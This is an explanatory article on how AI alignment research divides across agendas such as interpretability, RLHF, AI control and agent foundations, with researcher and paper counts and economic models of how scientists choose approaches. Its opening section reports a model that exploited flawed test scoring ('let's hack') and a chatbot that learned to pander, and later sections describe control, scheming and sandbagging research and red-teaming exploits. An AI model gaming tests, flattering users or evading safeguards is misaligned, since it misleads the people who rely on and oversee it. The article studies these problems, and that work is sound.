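# How alignment research is distributed across agendas, and why researchers concentrate on popular approaches

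## What an alignment agenda is and who works on one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It covers both today's chatbots and future systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them. The field began in the 2000s as a small branch of philosophy and mathematics. Today the large AI companies, dozens of nonprofits, some universities and a growing number of government institutes have teams working on it. Most of these researchers study the inner workings of current language models, train them or test them, while some other lines of work have only a handful of people each.

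Such research is needed because developers train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They choose a score, and training pushes the model towards whatever earns a high one, which may differ from what they had in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives examples. Training a chatbot on users' approval can teach it to pander to each user's opinions. Another model found flaws in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. The same worry applies to more capable systems, with higher stakes, because a model that competently pursues the wrong goal might hide this from its testers or resist correction.

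Alignment has no single definition. Casper and Mindermann quote a common one, which is making an AI's "goals, values, and behaviours" consistent with what its creators or operators intend. They add that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, current systems have, so in practice alignment research deals only with behaviour. The choice of definition affects who counts as an alignment researcher. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is a central case if alignment concerns only behaviour, and a mathematician who studies what it would mean for a machine to have a goal is a marginal one. The mathematician has a much better claim if the definition also includes goals and values.

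The boundary between alignment research and other AI research is also unclear. A model that follows instructions better is safer in some respects, and it also sells better. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. Ngo writes as a critic, but the practical difficulty is real. Teams that prepare models for release do much of the routine alignment work, and whether to count them is a judgement call.

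### What makes an agenda

In alignment research, an agenda is a line of research that several people or organisations share. Agendas have no official register or membership, so anyone who wants to list them has to decide where to draw the boundaries. The research consultancy Arb Research has done this in three annual reviews. The latest, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into some 70 agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, a body of work can count as an agenda because of similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

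Their example of a very coherent agenda is the circuits research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Chris Olah leads the interpretability team there, and its members share an aim and a family of methods. The review describes the procedure in its entry for this kind of work, *Reverse engineering*. Researchers break a model into interacting components, which they call circuits, describe the computation each component performs, and test that description by checking the component's causal effects. A newcomer can read the group's papers, see what it regards as the next problem, and start there.

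What Arb Research calls iterative alignment is the routine adjustment of models by optimising their outputs. Post-training teams, which turn a raw text-predictor into a usable assistant, do this work at most companies that build models. Arb Research put the agenda's size at over 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each one person's full working time), "in some sense". *Methodology* describes the agenda as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Many of the people involved may not think of themselves as belonging to an alignment agenda, and the reviewers had to reconstruct the reasoning on which such work would be enough. That reasoning depends on several assumptions, including that language models are not very dangerous and might scale all the way to human-level AI, that it is hard for a model to deceive people at the first attempt, and that tuning for wanted behaviour also removes the unwanted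 kind.

How popular an agenda looks depends partly on how finely the field is divided. Interpretability has around a dozen entries in the review, while AI control has one. The reviewers split and merged agendas as they worked, and they allowed the same paper to appear under several headings. They also changed their main division from the previous year's, between control and understanding, to one between black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which examine its internals. They exclude policy and misuse. They say they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper on. An agenda that is still in private notes and conversations therefore looks smaller in the review than it is.

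### The main agendas

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers in its mechanistic branch, which includes the circuits work, try to reverse-engineer the model. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to split a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can label. Other researchers use lighter tools such as a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the internal activity whether, for example, the model is being deceptive. Much of the appeal is that interpretability could catch a model that behaves well for bad reasons, which tests of its answers might miss.

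Alignment training changes the model itself. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the original model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some later variants omit the reward model. Others replace many of the human judgements with those of an AI that consults a written list of principles.

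Robustness researchers study whether models still behave well when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Red-teaming is the offensive side of this work. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), begins its definition with "attack current models and see what they do". Casper and Mindermann cite a 2025 study that crowd-sourced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 models in public use.

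Evals are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some measure dangerous abilities, for instance whether a model has the knowledge needed to make biological weapons or can copy itself to another computer. Others measure tendencies such as deception or sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). A model that can tell a test from ordinary use makes both kinds less reliable, so researchers have also built evals for that ability.

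Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot easily judge. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides. Arb Research describes the idea behind it as being that, in the limit, true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Another approach uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones and tracks where the supervision fails as the gap between them grows.

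AI control researchers assume that a model is misaligned and actively trying to get around its safeguards. They design procedures to extract useful work from the model while preventing sabotage, and do not try to improve its intentions. Casper and Mindermann use "control" more broadly, to mean any monitoring of a finished system and any intervention in it.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of goals, decisions and agency, mostly independent of current models. A typical problem is how an agent that can rewrite itself could keep its original goals. Other theorists work closer to machine learning. Some try to prove that a safety procedure would work given enough data and training time, and others want AI systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee of meeting a formal specification.

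Nearly all of this work concerns one model and its overseers. Multi-agent researchers study what happens when many AI systems bargain, compete or cooperate, and they borrow heavily from game theory. They worry that systems that each serve their own user well could together produce a result nobody wanted.

The agendas also rest on different guesses about how hard alignment will be. Arb Research labelled many of them by the case they target, which indicates how optimistic each one is. It labelled sparse autoencoders "average", along with the filters and monitors that companies put around a finished model, and labelled AI control and reverse engineering "worst-case". A researcher who changes agendas may therefore be preparing for a different level of difficulty, as well as taking on different daily tasks.

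### Employers and funders

The contributor list of the Singapore statement gives an idea of where people who work on alignment agendas are employed. It includes staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft; the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei; universities including Oxford and Tsinghua; government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea; and many nonprofits.

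The companies organise their safety work differently. Arb Research listed thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, including teams for interpretability, control, scalable alignment and model welfare, and most had a named leader. Google DeepMind has published a long document on its technical approach. When Arb's review appeared, OpenAI had several safety teams but no public alignment agenda, though one of its researchers, Boaz Barak, had published his personal views. Meta described safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research.

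Nonprofits tend to be narrower. Redwood Research is the organisation most closely associated with AI control, METR measures how long and complex a task AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that their developers did not intend. FAR.AI, founded in 2022, does research and also holds meetings for researchers in the field. Over 300 attended the one it held just before NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Professors and doctoral students work on alignment at universities, sometimes in dedicated centres such as Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The British government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, tests new models and funds outside research.

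Many newcomers enter through a fellowship, a funded programme of several months that pairs them with experienced mentors. MATS is a prominent example. Philanthropic funders support the fellowships and many of the nonprofits, mainly Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb Research's review.

Different agendas have different funders. According to the review's funding entries, "most of the industry" funds iterative alignment, while multi-agent work depends on Coefficient Giving, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a specialised charity. An agenda therefore needs philanthropic support to grow unless it has a commercial use.

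### From philosophy to experiment

The earliest researchers had no AI systems to experiment on. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 for philosophical work on humanity's long-term prospects. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, moved from public outreach to the mathematics of decision-making and logic. Its researchers hoped to understand an idealised agent before anyone built a real one. Work on learning systems followed within a few years. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained AI systems on human preferences, a method that led directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

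By 2020 it looked likely that advanced AI would be built from large neural networks, and the first circuits papers appeared that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. METR began work the same year under an earlier name, and Apollo Research and the first government institutes followed in 2023. Among the older organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and MIRI moved from research to communications and policy the same year. In May 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team, one of the main groups working on scalable oversight, less than a year after announcing it.

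A genealogy of the field compiled in 2026 gives rough numbers for this shift. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, publications, grants and public statements. Each entry has a date, a source, one of 129 actors and one of 18 research directions. Directions in the foundations and strategy family (agent foundations, forecasting, early work on human values and the philosophy of global risk) fall from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety, which includes interpretability, evals, RLHF, control and robustness, rises to about 60%, and governance accounts for most of the rest. Among actors, government bodies are absent from the early entries but make up 24% in the last period, close behind companies at 26% and researchers at 29%.

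The direction of the change is hardly in doubt, but the percentages deserve little weight. The first period contains nine events, so 67% is six events. The last contains 82, excluding grants and other payments, so 6% is about five. On these figures, the older work stayed roughly level while everything else grew. Event counts also reflect what the compiler collected rather than the amount of work done. The compiler searched recent years far more thoroughly than early ones, and the founding of a two-person organisation counts as much as that of a large one. Gaps in the table can also mislead. The last event for reward modelling dates from 2017, yet it became standard practice across the industry under the name RLHF.

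Nobody planned a change on this scale. Companies hired, funders chose among applications, mentors took on fellows, and researchers went where the problems looked promising. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". That understates his power, since his company disbanded a team. Still, no one can assign the field's researchers to agendas, so something else must explain how many people work on each one.

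## Counting researchers and papers by agenda

The number of people working on each agenda has to be estimated from staff lists or published work. Four counts from 2025 and 2026 attempt this. One adds up the staff of safety organisations. Arb Research's review lists a year of papers and posts, with a guess at the number of people behind most agendas. Two more recent counts classify papers accepted at large machine-learning conferences. All four find a lot of interpretability work and very little theory. They disagree about much of the rest, and they mostly miss one of the largest agendas, training commercial models to behave as people want.

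### Staff at safety organisations

The headcount dates from September 2025. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many FTEs each had. The technical safety list has 70 entries. The organisations still active had about 620 FTEs in total, up from about 300 in the compiler's estimate for 2022. Each organisation is assigned one category, such as interpretability or evals, and all of its staff are counted in that category.

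About 122 FTEs on this list work on interpretability, a fifth of the total. Three evals organisations (METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute) together have 100. The agent foundations groups that were still active have eight, with five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. MIRI, with ten, had stopped doing research the year before.

The ratio of 122 to 8 is less reliable than it looks, because 40 of the 122 are Anthropic's entire entry, which includes its teams for other agendas. Without that entry, the interpretability figure drops to 82. Other entries undercount interpretability. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs all went into a miscellaneous category, although some of them do interpretability. That category holds about 210 people, a third of the list, and the data don't show how they divide among agendas. Interpretability's real share could therefore be well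 above or below a fifth, but agent foundations would still be far smaller under any plausible recoding.

The count also mistakenly includes Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs short research sprints, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, so the total is too high by either 10 or 40.

The people missing from the list probably matter more. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the compiler had in effect counted people at self-described safety organisations. A university researcher who splits the week evenly between alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks doesn't appear, and neither does someone who works on safety full time in a department with another name. The list has about fifteen university groups, only one of them in China. Some staff at the listed organisations do other things, which inflates the total, but the critic expected the omissions to be larger. The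 compiler largely agreed.

Company staff are especially hard to count. The headcount includes 90 of them: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the newspaper columnist Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the people working on safety at such companies "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", or a few hundred people. Arb Research's figure for iterative alignment alone was over 500. All three could be roughly right, because Arb Research's figure covers the engineers who tune commercial chatbots and the other two probably don't.

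### A year of papers and posts

Arb Research counted outputs from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. According to *Methodology*, the reviewers collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and the AI posts on two discussion forums. A language model filtered the links, and the reviewers sorted the rest by hand. About 700 of more than 2,000 links remained. The reviewers also gave a range of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most agendas.

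Red-teaming has the most outputs of any agenda, with 57. Sparse coding, mainly work on sparse autoencoders, has 44 and an estimated 50–100 FTEs. Reverse engineering has 33 outputs and 100–200 FTEs. The review divides theory into nine agendas. Six have an estimated 1–10 FTEs, one has 5–10, and one has three people. The ninth, agent foundations, has no estimate.

If we add up the entries by family, interpretability has 202 of the 772 listed outputs (26%), spread over fourteen agendas, and the theory agendas have 65 (8%). Theory's share is much larger here than in the headcount, probably because the reviewers included forum posts, where theorists publish much of their work.

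The FTE ranges for the fourteen interpretability agendas sum to between 384 and 934, which is three to eight times the headcount's figure. The gap is partly due to Arb Research including academics whom the headcount missed, and partly due to double counting. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability begin with the same list of names, and both give 30–60 FTEs. Someone who trains sparse autoencoders and also uses them to steer models can appear under two or three headings. The ranges are therefore more useful for ranking agendas than for adding them up. The low end for reverse engineering is ten times the high end for most theory agendas, and double counting is unlikely to reverse that order.

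The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and errors got through. Staff of AE Studio, a company with its own small agenda, pointed out that the titles of its listed outputs were invented, although the links were correct. The review also collected everything by 120 known researchers, which favours people who are already well known in the field, and it misses unpublished work. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers explain the increase by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown," so the counts can't show how much the field grew.

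### Papers at the main conferences

Conference proceedings avoid some of these problems, because the list of accepted papers is complete and public. A 2026 count covered all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, though its 2026 data include only ICLR and ICML. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or none of these. It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety and assigned each to one of 17 subdomains.

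Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers). Nine-tenths of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals mainly reflect the last three years.

The newest count, in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026), covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten venues, including the same three conferences and others on language technology and AI ethics. Silva classified the whole field to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and found that no safety paper names them in its abstract. One model screened every paper, and a second pass kept the 2,182 in which safety was a main aim or as important as the other aims. Interpretability accounts for 35% of these, red-teaming for 19% and alignment training for 18%, so three of the 19 subdomains make up 72%.

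Silva tested the labels by having a model from another developer label samples of the papers. The two models put 85% of papers in the same broad group of subdomains, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They also agreed on 85% of papers about whether safety was central enough for the paper to count, but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers pass that test and two models would often agree by chance. The breakdown of safety papers across these groups is therefore more reliable than their total number.

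The two conference counts agree closely, but they aren't independent. Both used models from the same family and similar lists of subdomains, and they cover many of the same papers, so any shared blind spots would affect both.

Silva's yearly figures also show that shares can mislead in a field that grows this fast, because an agenda's share can fall while its number of papers rises. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of 34 safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% of 1,282 in 2025. That is a change from six papers to about eight, though Silva writes that the agenda "almost disappeared". Interpretability and monitoring together grew from 19 papers to more than 400 over the same period, but their share fell from 56% to 33% because red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training grew faster.

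### How concentrated the papers are

A single number makes it easier to compare distributions. A common choice is the sum of squared shares, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If subdomain *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of the papers, the index is

H = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

Squaring gives large subdomains extra weight. If all *n* subdomains had an equal share of 1/*n*, H would be *n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*. So 1/H is the number of equal subdomains that would be as concentrated as the real ones. H is also the chance that two papers drawn at random (with replacement) belong to the same subdomain.

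For the three-conference count the calculation runs as follows.

| Subdomain | Papers | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 0.282 | 0.0796 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 0.196 | 0.0385 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 0.128 | 0.0164 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 0.123 | 0.0151 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 0.085 | 0.0073 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 0.070 | 0.0050 |
| Eleven others | 267 | 0.115 | 0.0020 (sum of eleven squares) |
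| All | 2,328 | 1 | 0.164 |

The top four of the 17 subdomains have 1,698 papers, or 73% of the total. The Herfindahl index (H), the sum of the squared shares, is about 0.164. Its inverse is 6.1, so the papers are about as concentrated as they would be if they were split equally among six subdomains. The eleven smallest subdomains barely affect this result. Silva's figures for 19 subdomains give an H of 0.204, equivalent to about five equal subdomains.

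The index depends heavily on how the compilers divided research into agendas. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness both study how models behave under attack, and another compiler might well merge them. That would raise H to 0.195 and lower the equivalent number to about five. Splitting interpretability into fourteen equal parts, the number of agendas in Arb Research's review, would lower H to 0.09 and raise the equivalent number to eleven. In both cases the index would change even though the research stayed the same. An index of this kind can show whether a field is becoming more concentrated under a fixed set of categories, but its level on its own means little.

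### Where the counts disagree

The table compares the four counts for five agendas. The figures for Arb Research and the headcount are sums of their individual entries.

| Agenda | Headcount (FTEs) | Arb Research (outputs in one year) | Three conferences (papers) | Silva (papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 202 | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | no category | 18 | 457 | 398 |
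| Evals | 100 | 126 | 89 | 25 |
| AI control | 11 | 22 | 9 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 10 | 27 | 37 |

AI control illustrates the problem. Arb Research found 22 outputs in a single year, while the three conferences accepted nine papers in eight years. This is partly because researchers only set out control as a separate agenda around 2023, and conference papers lag behind preprints. Much of the work also comes out as preprints, blog posts and workshop papers, which both conference counts exclude. The classifiers had to choose one main subdomain for each paper, so a control paper about watching a model for sabotage could easily end up under monitoring. The headcount of 11 FTEs also leaves out control researchers at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, who were counted in other categories, so it covers only the staff of Redwood Research and one tiny organisation.

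Agent foundations shows the reverse pattern, with three times as many papers as control at the three conferences but fewer than half as many outputs in Arb Research's review. Which of the two agendas looks more neglected therefore depends on the source.

Evals account for 16% of the staff in the headcount but about 4% of safety papers at the three conferences, even when papers on scheming and deception are counted with those on dangerous capabilities. The same two categories make up 1% of Silva's count. Organisations that test models tend to publish the results themselves soon after a release, and a finding about one model goes out of date quickly. The evals figure also depends on how papers are categorised. Silva lists 91 papers on evaluations of harm and trustworthiness under a separate heading, and including them would raise the evals count from 25 to 116.

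The 18 outputs for alignment training are those Arb Research's review lists under iterative alignment. Alignment training has more people per listed paper than any other agenda. Much of their work goes into products, and much of what they publish isn't presented as safety research.

### What counts as safety

All these counts depend on which papers the compilers classified as safety research, and their criteria differed widely. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broad definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. They searched the proceedings of twelve venues for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 papers that matched only the safety terms. That is more than Silva found, even though they didn't yet have access to the 2025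 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML.

Silva matched many papers across the two datasets. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's screening classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Some of the general machine-learning papers used safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

The choice of definition also changes which agendas rank highest. Silva counted interpretability work as safety research if it gave general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it studied a toy model. Silva counted adversarial robustness work only if it studied language models or agents, and classified robustness work on ordinary image classifiers as reliability. There are reasons for both rules, but together they make it easier for an interpretability paper to be counted than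 for a robustness paper. The rules may explain why the two conference counts differ for the early years. Interpretability already led in 2020 in Silva's count, while adversarial robustness led until 2023 in the three-conference count.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) divided the safety literature by type of harm. They searched for keywords on topics such as factual errors, hate speech, inappropriate content and malicious use, and found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of all papers at the venues they examined. The largest areas were information hazards, mainly factuality, and discrimination and hate speech. Interpretability was not one of their areas. The three-conference count, by contrast, excludes work on factuality because it concerns truthfulness.

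Labelling papers by hand doesn't remove the problem. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 safety papers from peer-reviewed venues and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They sorted proposed solutions into eight families and 70 narrower categories, and one of them gave each paper up to three labels. They compared these papers with a similar number on AI ethics. Among the 95% of papers in the combined set that didn't engage seriously with the other field, 20% addressed robustness and resistance to attack, twice the share that addressed reward modelling. Since safety researchers produce most of the robustness work, its share of the safety papers alone must be higher than 20%. The collection also includes a good deal of work on how reinforcement-learning agents explore without causing damage, a topic with no separate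 heading in the two conference counts.

RLHF is the most important example of an agenda that is no longer counted as safety research. The 2026 genealogy of the field searched arXiv for RLHF, reward models and newer methods that don't use a separate reward model, and found 25 papers from 2021, 275 from 2023 and 1,777 from 2025. A similar search for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing found 69 papers from 2021 and 657 from 2025. These counts are approximate, because keyword searches pick up irrelevant papers and the genealogy widened its search terms more than once. Still, the RLHF search found nearly three times as many papers from 2025 as the interpretability search did.

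Now that the method is standard practice in the industry, a typical paper on it proposes a more stable or more efficient way to train on preferences and reports higher scores for helpfulness or mathematics. Its abstract doesn't mention misaligned AI. A classifier that looks for safety as a main aim will label such a paper general machine learning, which is correct under that criterion.

Interpretability leads the conference counts partly because the classifier left out most mainstream papers on RLHF. Its lead over alignment training at the three conferences is 200 papers in eight years. If the classifier had accepted even a modest number of the RLHF papers, alignment training would be the largest subdomain. Leaving them out makes sense when counting the people trying to understand or prevent misalignment, but a measure of how much work goes into making models do what people want would have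 to include them.

### Who writes the papers

The 2026 conference count also checked the full text of the safety papers for links to safety organisations, fellowships and funders. It compared author affiliations and acknowledgements with a list of these groups, and a language model verified each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available did, or 16%.

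Papers with a connection therefore increased thirtyfold, and papers without one rose from four to 804. The 16% is a minimum, because the list was incomplete and the search covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, which would raise the figure to only about 17%.

No organisation accounts for much of the total. Of about 2,300 papers over the whole period, Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The fellowship MATS led the most papers, with 48.

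Safety papers at the three conferences doubled from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, while the compiler of the headcount estimated that technical safety staff had been growing by about 21% a year. Existing staff would have had to become far more productive to write all the extra papers. Most of these came from people outside the organisations on the list, which helps to explain why papers grew faster than staff.

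Many of those people seem to work on safety only briefly. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who had written safety or ethics papers, and 78% of them had written only one. Some had just entered the field and will write more. Others were presumably students and machine-learning researchers for whom safety was one topic among several. Explanations of what alignment researchers work on usually involve safety fellowships, specialised funders and a few well-known organisations. But those institutions had no visible part in most recent conference papers on safety, whose authors chose their topics under the ordinary incentives of a university or company research career.

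## Why shared credit draws too many researchers to one approach

Philosophers and economists have modeled how scientists who choose their own work divide themselves among competing approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose that method. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, so they never find it.

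The community needed a few chemists on the method that everyone thought was worse, even though no individual chemist made a mistake. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they persisted, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

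### The marginal researcher and the average one

Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the probability that the method produces the answer if *n* people work on it. In the simplest version, the first few people add a lot and later ones add less and less:

*p*(*n*) = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly its chance approaches *p* as more people work on it.

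An illustration with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose that a field has 100 researchers and two approaches. Approach A can work with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.3. If an approach can work, *n* people find the solution with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/20), so 20 people have a 63% chance of finding it and 60 people have a 95% chance. With *n* people on A and the rest on B, the expected number of successes is

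*S*(*n*) = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−*n*/20)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(100−*n*)/20)).

This is highest when one more person would add the same amount to either approach, which means that the two marginal contributions are equal:

(0.6/20) × e^(−*n*/20) = (0.3/20) × e^(−(100−*n*)/20)

Taking logarithms gives *n* = 50 + 10 ln 2, or about 57, so the best split is 57 people on A and 43 on B. B gets nearly half the people despite its poorer odds because a 58th person on A would add very little. If the field had only a dozen people, the best split by the same calculation would be everyone on A.

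Kitcher then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize. A researcher's expected credit is therefore the method's probability of success divided by the number of people using it. People switch until that average is the same on both sides:

0.6 × (1 − e^(−*n*/20)) / *n* = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(100−*n*)/20)) / (100 − *n*)

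Solving this numerically gives about 72 people on A and 28 on B. At that point each researcher can expect about 0.008 of a prize, and nobody can do better by switching. Yet moving one person from A to B would lower A's expected successes by about 0.0008 and raise B's by about 0.0036. Nobody has a reason to make that move, because people on A count all the credit they collect as a gain, even though most of it would otherwise go to others on A and so adds nothing for the field.

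| How researchers choose | On A | On B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best odds, ignoring everyone else | 100 | 0 | 0.596 |
| Equal expected credit | 72 | 28 | 0.810 |
| Equal marginal contribution | 57 | 43 | 0.830 |

This imaginary field loses 2.5% of its expected successes under shared credit. It would lose 28% if everyone picked the approach with the best odds, as the high-minded chemists did. Kitcher therefore viewed ambition quite favourably, because people who want a prize have a reason to avoid a crowd, and under some conditions this brings them very close to the best split.

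The size of the loss depends on how many people are available relative to how many each approach needs. If each approach needed two and a half times as many people for the same progress (e^(−*n*/50) in place of e^(−*n*/20)), the best split would be 67 to 33, but equal credit would put 91 people on A, and the loss would be 6%. With 200 people and the original e^(−*n*/20), the loss would be under 1%, because both approaches would have nearly all the people they could use.

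The favourite approach isn't always the overcrowded one. Suppose B is an easy problem that a handful of people can finish (a scale of 2 instead of 20), while A is a long one (a scale of 50). The best split is then 91 people on A and 9 on B, but equal credit puts 42 on B. Those 42 share the credit for a result that nine people would almost certainly have reached if it was there to be found. Sharing credit equally draws too many people to whichever approach has the largest gap between its average and marginal returns. A large share of a field's people or papers is therefore not enough to show that an agenda has too many.

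### Approaches that need a critical mass

Some approaches produce little until several people are working on them. Kitcher's other return function is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when the approach has all the people it can use. If that number is *m*, then for *n* below *m*

*p*(*n*) = *p* × (3*n*² − 2*n*³/*m*) / *m*².

If the odds remain 0.6 and 0.3, and 30 people are enough to exhaust either approach, any split with at least 30 people on each gives the maximum of 0.9 expected successes. Equal credit would keep 67 people on the likelier approach and 33 on the other, which is one of these ideal splits.

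But the field may never reach the maximum. If all 100 people start on A, each can expect 0.006 of a prize, and a single person who moved to B could expect only 0.001. So nobody moves, and the field stays at 0.6 expected successes, a third below the maximum. If eight people moved together, each would be slightly better off, and others would then have a reason to join them. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors can help by taking their students with them when they change methods.

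This seems a more serious problem for small alignment agendas than the gap between 57 and 72. Arb Research estimates that most theory agendas have between one and ten FTEs. If such an agenda needs a dozen people before its members can check and build on one another's work, a lone newcomer has little reason to join, however promising the agenda is. The argument fails if two or three people are enough, and the models can't be used to determine how many are needed.

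### How science divides credit

Scientists usually choose from many projects of unequal importance. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren built a model of that choice, which Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a student project, set out and extended. Each project *j* has an importance *w*ⱼ. Researcher *i* succeeds at it with probability *p*ᵢⱼ, independently of anyone else working on it. Society gains *w*ⱼ if at least one person succeeds, so the total expected value is

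*W* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × (1 − Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)),

where the product covers the people working on project *j*. Everyone who succeeds at a project gets an equal share of *w*ⱼ as credit. Kleinberg and Oren proved that when no researcher can gain by switching, the total value is at least half of the best possible. Selfish choices can therefore waste a lot in this model, but never more than half.

That guarantee depends on researchers having to split the credit, and Carmon and colleagues doubt that they do. In their experience, when two groups publish very similar results at about the same time, each gets much more than half the credit, partly because later papers tend to cite both. In the extreme case, everyone who succeeds gets full credit. If there are then as many projects as researchers, all certain to succeed, and one project is slightly more important than the rest, every researcher chooses it, and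 the field completes one project when it could have completed all of them. The same happens if each researcher loses a tenth of the credit by sharing, as long as that project is more than about 11% more important than the others.

Full credit for everyone would also put all 100 researchers in the earlier example on A. Machine-learning conferences seem to lie between the two cases. They can accept several similar papers on interpretability and count each as a full publication, but a result that others have already published is harder to place. Crowding should be worse the closer each paper comes to earning full credit. Fear of being beaten to a result reduces crowding. When Carmon and colleagues added a penalty for researchers whose project someone else completes, the worst case for equally able researchers improved from a factor of two to less than 1.5.

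Often the credit goes to whoever finishes first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that this custom benefits society by the way it allocates people among research programmes. The argument is strongest when repeating a discovery has little value. For example, once one group has found the structure of DNA, the world gains little if another group finds it again. Suppose that, in the illustration, A and B succeed or fail independently and the field needs only one solution. The best split is then about 63 to 37, because some of B's successes would only duplicate A's. The 72 people whom equal credit puts on A are therefore closer to the best number.

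Alignment agendas mostly don't compete for a single prize in this way. A developer with a monitor that catches sabotage might well still want to understand how the model represents its goals. Strevens's defence also has a weakness that matters in any young field. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that it relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages others from checking the discovery.

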